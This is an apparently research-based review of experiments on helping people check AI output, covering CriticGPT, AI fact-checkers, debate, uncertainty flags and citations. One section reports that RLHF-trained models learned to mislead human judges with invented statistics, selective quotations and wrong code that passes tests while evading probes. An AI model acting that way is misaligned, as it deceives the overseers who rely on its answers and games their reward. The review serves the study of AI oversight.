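In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. ChatGPT had written the code for real requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a separate model in the GPT-4 family, but it was closely related to the versions of ChatGPT in the study because it started from the same checkpoint.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored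 highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less often about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. On code containing errors that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

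Neither set of bugs is representative of a model's mistakes. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious than usual. People had already caught every naturally occurring bug, so these were probably easier to find than the ones nobody had noticed.

CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this with a search procedure that generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

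reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers don't know which setting is best for the people using the critiques.

In another condition, contractors edited a draft critique from CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing the model's mistakes.

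McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on mostly non-code answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had already flagged.

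### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used a task closer to checking a biography. It took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini that careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of them correctly. People recruited online averaged 75.1% individually, and their majority verdicts were correct 80.6% of the time.

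The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used for the test, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

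They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with these harder sentences. There were ten groups of about 72 people each. Nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the tenth worked without help. Only a list of search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

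The groups that also saw the fact-checker's written reasoning and verdicts received something close to a critique. One reached 86% when the verdict was right, but these groups did significantly worse than the unaided group when the verdict was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. People seem to have relied on the verdict instead of using the reasoning to test it.

When Jain and colleagues gave people only the evidence and again used the AI's verdict for the easier sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped significantly with the hard sentences, and people were less accurate when they saw the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, than when they had no help. Critiques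 that help beginners may therefore hinder people with more practice.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with newer models. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, bias, unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or had Gemini split the question into smaller parts and draft answers to most of them. Both kinds of help test whether people can find the error in a model's written reasoning, though neither is a critique.

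Taking the most common answer among three people, overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller parts. These averages hide a large change in which questions people got right:

| Questions | Change with Sonnet's candidate answers | Change with Gemini's smaller parts |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| The model answers wrongly | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

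People who saw the models' work corrected fewer of the models' errors than people who didn't. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but listed the right one lower down, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't just following it.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the differences. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidate answers. The assistant had no web search for those questions, so poor suggestions, rather than people's willingness to trust them, may explain part of the fall.

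### Debate with human judges

One group in Jain and colleagues' study saw a one-round debate, with one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They were about as accurate as without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. People may have ignored the arguments because together they were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

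*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a longer exchange in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources they had been given. The human judge could question them over three rounds. The comparison group questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. Judges recorded a verdict and their confidence before and after the exchange. The study found that debate helped. The questioning might explain why this result differs from DeepMind's, but the studies also used different claims and comparison groups.

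*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate helped people, but it didn't help weaker AI judges. Experiments that use a weak model in place of a human judge could therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Newer critics and their mistakes

Newer models can find many errors in long documents. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) introduced 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. No human reviewers took part, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. Combining the reviews would also combine their false alarms, so a reader could have to sort through many of them to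 find the 93 errors.

Scientists who have read AI-written reviews have mixed opinions of them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. In some of the 320 written responses, people praised the AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while in others they complained that the AI had misread the paper it was reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. One wrote that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human ones made points that come only from years of experience. These comments show that experts value some of the critiques, but they don't measure how many more errors people find by reading them.

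People also have to notice when the critic is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The researchers inserted errors into some of its assessments and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely deferred to the AI, but they were no less likely to change their own ratings after an assessment with an inserted error (21% of cases) than after a correct one (17%).

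Newer models therefore write better critiques, but it is less clear that people have become better at using them. If a critic model finds 71 of 100 errors, a checker who accepts everything it reports will find far more errors than most people could alone. But the checker adds little unless they can reject the critic's mistakes or find some of the other 29 errors, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that reading a model's work can make it harder to find what the model missed.

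### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Many oversight experiments record only whether the judge accepted or rejected an answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also check whether the judge found the real flaw. Suppose a critique of the mathematician's biography says her birth year is wrong, when the real error is the co-author. A judge who believes the critique would be right to reject the biography, but would then change the correct birth year and leave the wrong co-author in place.

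Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. avoided this problem in their tests with inserted flaws because someone had described each flaw beforehand. FindTheFlaws extends the approach to harder material, with five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed that each solution was correct or identified its errors. After annotators checked for ambiguous questions, the usable examples numbered 222 in medicine, 382 in science, 190 in mathematics and 1,266 in programming. Another set labels each sentence in answers on surgery, law and Lojban, which would suit tests of flags on single claims.

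The programming set also includes arguments with the right verdict, that the program is faulty, but the wrong bug. A critic could use such an argument to persuade a judge who looks only at the verdict. Recchia and colleagues tested models on the datasets and found that the models' ability varied widely. Researchers could use the datasets in experiments with human checkers, but the work doesn't include an experiment testing whether critiques help.

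### When training makes errors harder to see

Critiques are most useful when an answer looks right but is wrong, and some training makes such answers more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Without a critic's help, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python then judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten.

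The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. For the reading task, the first reward imitated judgements of similar answers, and the second imitated users' general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
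| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model had to pass only two simple tests to earn its reward, because people in a pilot study had relied on such tests. Its wrong programs passed all the tests that the human judges wrote, and were harder to read.

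Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. A probe detected deliberately trained sabotage almost perfectly but did little better than chance on programs written by the RLHF-trained models, so a developer can't assume that probes will catch such errors.

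A critic trained on human approval could learn to persuade in the same way. CriticGPT had some protection because the contractors who ranked its critiques usually knew which bug it should have found, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test it on answers optimized to win approval. Wen and colleagues note that most research on critiques and debate leaves out misleading errors. They name Saunders and colleagues as an exception, but people wrote the misleading summaries in that study.

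*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of the finding. In the study, RLHF raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. The study measured ratings and language, so it doesn't show whether people missed more errors.

### More errors found, or less time spent

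A critique can help someone find more errors without making their work any shorter. Several of these experiments recorded time, but only Saunders and colleagues directly compared the time people took with and without critiques:

| Experiment | What it recorded | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Time per summary | About the same with and without critiques, or slightly longer with them |
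| McAleese and colleagues | Time to write a critique | A median of about 50 minutes, with no comparison between aided and unaided work |
| Jain and colleagues | Ratings per hour | An average of 14.2 across the ten groups, with no separate figure for each kind of help |
| Shi and colleagues | Time per question | Their comparison of aided and unaided people concerns accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | Time per answer | The full three minutes for reading; for programs, 540 seconds before RLHF and 558 after |

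Wen and colleagues used the times to rule out that people had tried less hard after training. Their figures don't measure the effect of critiques.

In the summary experiment, people took slightly longer with help because they had more flaws to write down. If the time had been equal, the rise from 0.62 to 0.96 valid findings would mean 55% more per hour. But Saunders and colleagues asked checkers to keep going until they had probably covered every flaw, so they had little chance to finish early. The task also took no more than about ten minutes. A test of time saved would have to let people stop once they were satisfied, then count the errors they missed.

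The DeepMind study reduced human work by using the fact-checker's confidence rather than anything it wrote. People had to judge only 280 of the 1,918 sentences (about 15%), and the combined verdicts were more accurate than those of people or the AI alone.

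## Whether flags and citations save checking time

Flags can narrow what people check within a single answer, much as the fact-checker's confidence did in the DeepMind study. Suppose a checker needs three minutes for each of the ten claims in the mathematician's biography. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded similar averages of 2.7 and 3.5 minutes per check with two different displays. The table compares some ways to spend the time.

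| Claims checked | Minutes | Expected errors found | Share of all expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30 | 0.96 | 100% |
| A and B (co-author and birth year) | 6 | 0.80 | 83% |
| Two at random | 6 | 0.19 | 20% |
| A only | 3 | 0.50 | 52% |
| A, B and four others | 18 | 0.88 | 92% |

Checking claims A and B takes 7.5 minutes per error found. Checking the other eight claims would take another 24 minutes, and they contain only 0.16 expected errors, which works out to 150 minutes per error.

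The last two rows show the effects of bad calibration. A model that is overconfident about the birth year flags only the co-author, and a checker who relies on its flags misses almost half of the expected errors. An underconfident model flags four safe claims as well, and the checker spends 12 more minutes to find 0.08 more errors.

Flags also save less time if the flagged claims take longest to check, which is likely, since models tend to be unsure of obscure facts. Suppose the co-author takes 21 minutes to check and the other nine claims take one minute each. Checking everything still takes 30 minutes, but checking only A and B now takes 22, so the flags save 8 minutes instead of 24. They save no time for a checker who has to verify every claim anyway, and they add time for someone who would otherwise have checked nothing.

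The 2023 paper *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* describes an experiment in which people compared cars using either a search engine or a language model. Those using the model took 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and were about as accurate on routine questions. On a question that the model tended to get wrong, 47% of them chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users, so part of the time they saved was time they should have spent checking the model's answers.

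### Highlights and confidence marks

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a program that marks doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used it on one answer. On another, they used a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. For each answer, they chose five statements to check before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

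The task took 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 with the labels. People spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without an error when using U-Lens, and 1.75 when using the labels. Their verdicts were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but there were so few people that this difference could be due to chance.

People made five checks either way, so they didn't save time by making fewer checks. About two thirds of the saving came from faster checks, probably because the explanations told people what to look for. Ten of the 18 people said U-Lens helped them word a question to a model or decide what to look for on a web page. A flag that names the possible mistake, such as confusing Harold Finch with his brother, may therefore save more time than one that only marks the text.

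The experiment can't show how much time flags save compared with no flags, because both displays marked doubtful text. Mei and colleagues also left out nearly flawless answers, where false alarms would probably take up more of the checker's time.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but one group saw uncertainty marks on individual words, another saw them on each step of the reasoning, a third saw a single score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no marks. The groups did not differ significantly in time or accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

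The marks changed how people behaved. Marks on words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People who saw marks on reasoning steps searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without marks, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged the answer's reliability from the marks instead of looking for outside evidence. If so, the marks discouraged people from checking sources, which flags are meant to encourage.

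The quality of the marks may explain why accuracy didn't improve. The researchers produced them with common methods, including token probabilities and the model's own statements of doubt, and didn't select answers where these methods worked well. They note that such scores are often overconfident.

Better flags can help people catch errors. In a second experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, the search tool, now running on OpenAI's GPT-3, highlighted a measurement in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. On the question with a wrong measurement, accuracy rose from 26% without highlights to 53% with red highlights, and to 58% when the tool also highlighted high-confidence measurements in green.

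This improvement took extra time. Most people without highlights decided after one query, while most of those with highlights asked at least one more. The researchers also made the test favourable by arranging for the wrong measurement to have low confidence and supplying the model with the right measurements for later queries. The experiment therefore shows that people may act on a good flag, but it doesn't measure how often a model would produce one.

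In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The advice was wrong half the time. Highlighting uncertain words, identified from token probabilities, made people less likely to adopt wrong advice, but they also tended to reject more of the right advice, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

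Of the three methods the researchers tried, only a fixed reminder to verify the advice significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice on these questions. None of the three did so on a second task, estimating quantities. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time. Still, a developer should compare flags with a general warning as well as with no warning, since some of the benefit of flags may come from making people more careful.

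Checkers also need to know what a confidence mark means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. In the accompanying experiment with 5,151 people, confidence marks and source labels only slightly changed how people perceived the answers, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

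### Sources beside an answer

A source can save time if it replaces a longer search. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people who checked facts that an AI system had extracted from news articles about science. One group had the whole article, and another had three passages that a keyword search picked from it. A third group had only a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

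The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's averages and doesn't appear in the paper itself. If people detect a share d of the wrong answers, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1).

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
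| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The passages cut checking time by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy. The explanations cut it by 45%, but people then missed about 60% of the wrong answers instead of about 26%. Most of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. A developer who measured only speed and overall accuracy might choose the explanations, even though people miss many more errors with them.

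The passages were less helpful for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. People with passages were somewhat less accurate on these than people with the whole article, though the difference could be due to chance. A search program chose the passages, not the model that wrote the answer. A model that picks its own evidence may pick a misleading quote, as GopherCite sometimes did.

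Links to whole web pages had a different effect on time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with the help of an AI system that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with three links to real and relevant pages. For answers without a written explanation, the links had these effects:

| AI answer | Agreement without links | Agreement with links | Minutes without links | Minutes with links |
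|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 0.89 | 1.39 |

Links improved people's judgement but made them take longer, especially when the answer was wrong and the sources contradicted it. Even with links, people agreed with about two thirds of the wrong answers. That share rose again to 76.9% when the system added a written explanation to the links.

The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Irons and colleagues compared short passages with a whole article that people had to search, so the passages replaced some of their reading. In the other experiment, people without links had nothing to read beyond the AI's answer. A citation saves time for people who would have looked for the source anyway and adds time for those who wouldn't.

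### How often people open the source

In the link experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and people clicked at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they had any. When people clicked, they took 2.11 minutes to answer and were right 60% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49% when they didn't. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time.

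Other studies found lower rates. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They checked at least one citation in 9.8% of the answers that had them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked on about 12% of the references in ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement of the nine.

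In ordinary web searches, people seem to open sources even less. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Many of those searches were probably about trivial matters, and nobody had asked the users to check anything.

People describe themselves as more careful than the click studies suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verify what a language model writes, and 51% said they verify some of it. The click studies involved different people, and the people surveyed could have checked without opening a citation. Still, a developer should record what checkers do instead of asking them.

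Citations raise trust even when people don't open them. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but that five citations did not raise trust significantly further. Random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions, raised trust less than relevant ones but, according to the researchers, still raised it. People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because the citation disappointed them or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

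A citation that doesn't support its claim can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the biography cites an obituary as evidence that Finch was the co-author, but the obituary never mentions him. If 10 out of 100 readers open the obituary, those 10 can discover the problem, but the other 90 may trust the claim more than if it had no citation.

### Unflagged claims that seem safe

Flags can create the same false confidence in the rest of an answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. It adds that the risk is greatest for errors a model repeats consistently, such as the misprinted birth year.

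Some evidence suggests that readers may check less carefully when a system flags no errors or reports high confidence. Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens raised concerns about reading only the parts it marked, and one said they hadn't read the unmarked text very carefully. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they didn't need to. But 13 of the U-Lens users said the marks drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. These self-reports don't show how many unflagged errors people missed because of the marks.

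Whether this narrower attention does harm depends on how many errors the flags cover compared with how many a checker would find without them. Suppose a checker without flags would find 74% of the errors, the rate calculated above for people with the whole article. If they read only flagged text and the flags covered 56% of the errors, as the probes did in the RLFR experiment, they would find fewer errors, though in less time. With flags on claims A and B, which cover 83%, they would find more. The 74% and the 56% come from different tasks, but the comparison shows why a developer needs to measure how many errors a checker would find without flags.

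An employer can estimate how often unflagged claims are false by having checkers verify a random sample. If the model flags both A and B, each remaining claim has a 2% chance of being false. If it flags only A, the other nine claims have an average chance of about 5%. Checking one random unflagged claim in each of 100 biographies would take five hours and find about two errors in the first case and five in the second. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so a reliable estimate would need several hundred checks, which would use up part of the time the flags had saved.

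### Medicine, software and professional checkers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports on an AI verifier that compared claims with European guidelines for treating heart disease. Only 45% to 51% of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations, so a doctor reviewing them would check about two rejected claims for each real error. Most of the rejected claims had wording that changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation, which takes careful reading to judge. Experts judged 95% of the accepted claims to be clinically correct, so about one in 20 of those may still need attention.

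In that system, a program tried to correct the rejected claims, and only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. Automatic correction could save doctors more time than flags they have to review themselves. However, these figures measure the quality of the verifier and the answers, not how long doctors spend checking the answers. The flags also came from a separate verifier, so they don't show how well a model flags its own errors.

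Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which programmers finished tasks faster when the system highlighted code they would probably need to edit. Some low-probability words need no editing, so training a model to flag what the checker will change might save more time than basing flags on token probabilities.

Irons and colleagues modelled their task on data extraction in research, medicine and law, but tested members of the public on short articles. They expect professionals might be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. Professionals also have longer documents to search, so a good passage could save them more than the 13 seconds per answer saved in the experiment.

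None of these experiments with people used a model trained to flag its own errors. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest. They had a model without this training state its doubts about each reasoning step, and showed a control group the same answers without the doubts. Seeing the doubts made no significant difference to time or accuracy, but a model trained to flag its errors might give better warnings.

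Researchers could isolate the effect of this training by giving checkers the same answers with the trained model's flags, the untrained model's flags, an equal number of randomly placed flags, or no flags. Checkers would stop when they were satisfied, and the researchers would record the minutes spent and the errors left. The random flags are needed because any flags can make people finish sooner by giving them fewer claims to check. If checkers with the trained model's flags save no more time than those with random flags but leave fewer errors, the benefit of the trained model's flags is accuracy rather than speed.
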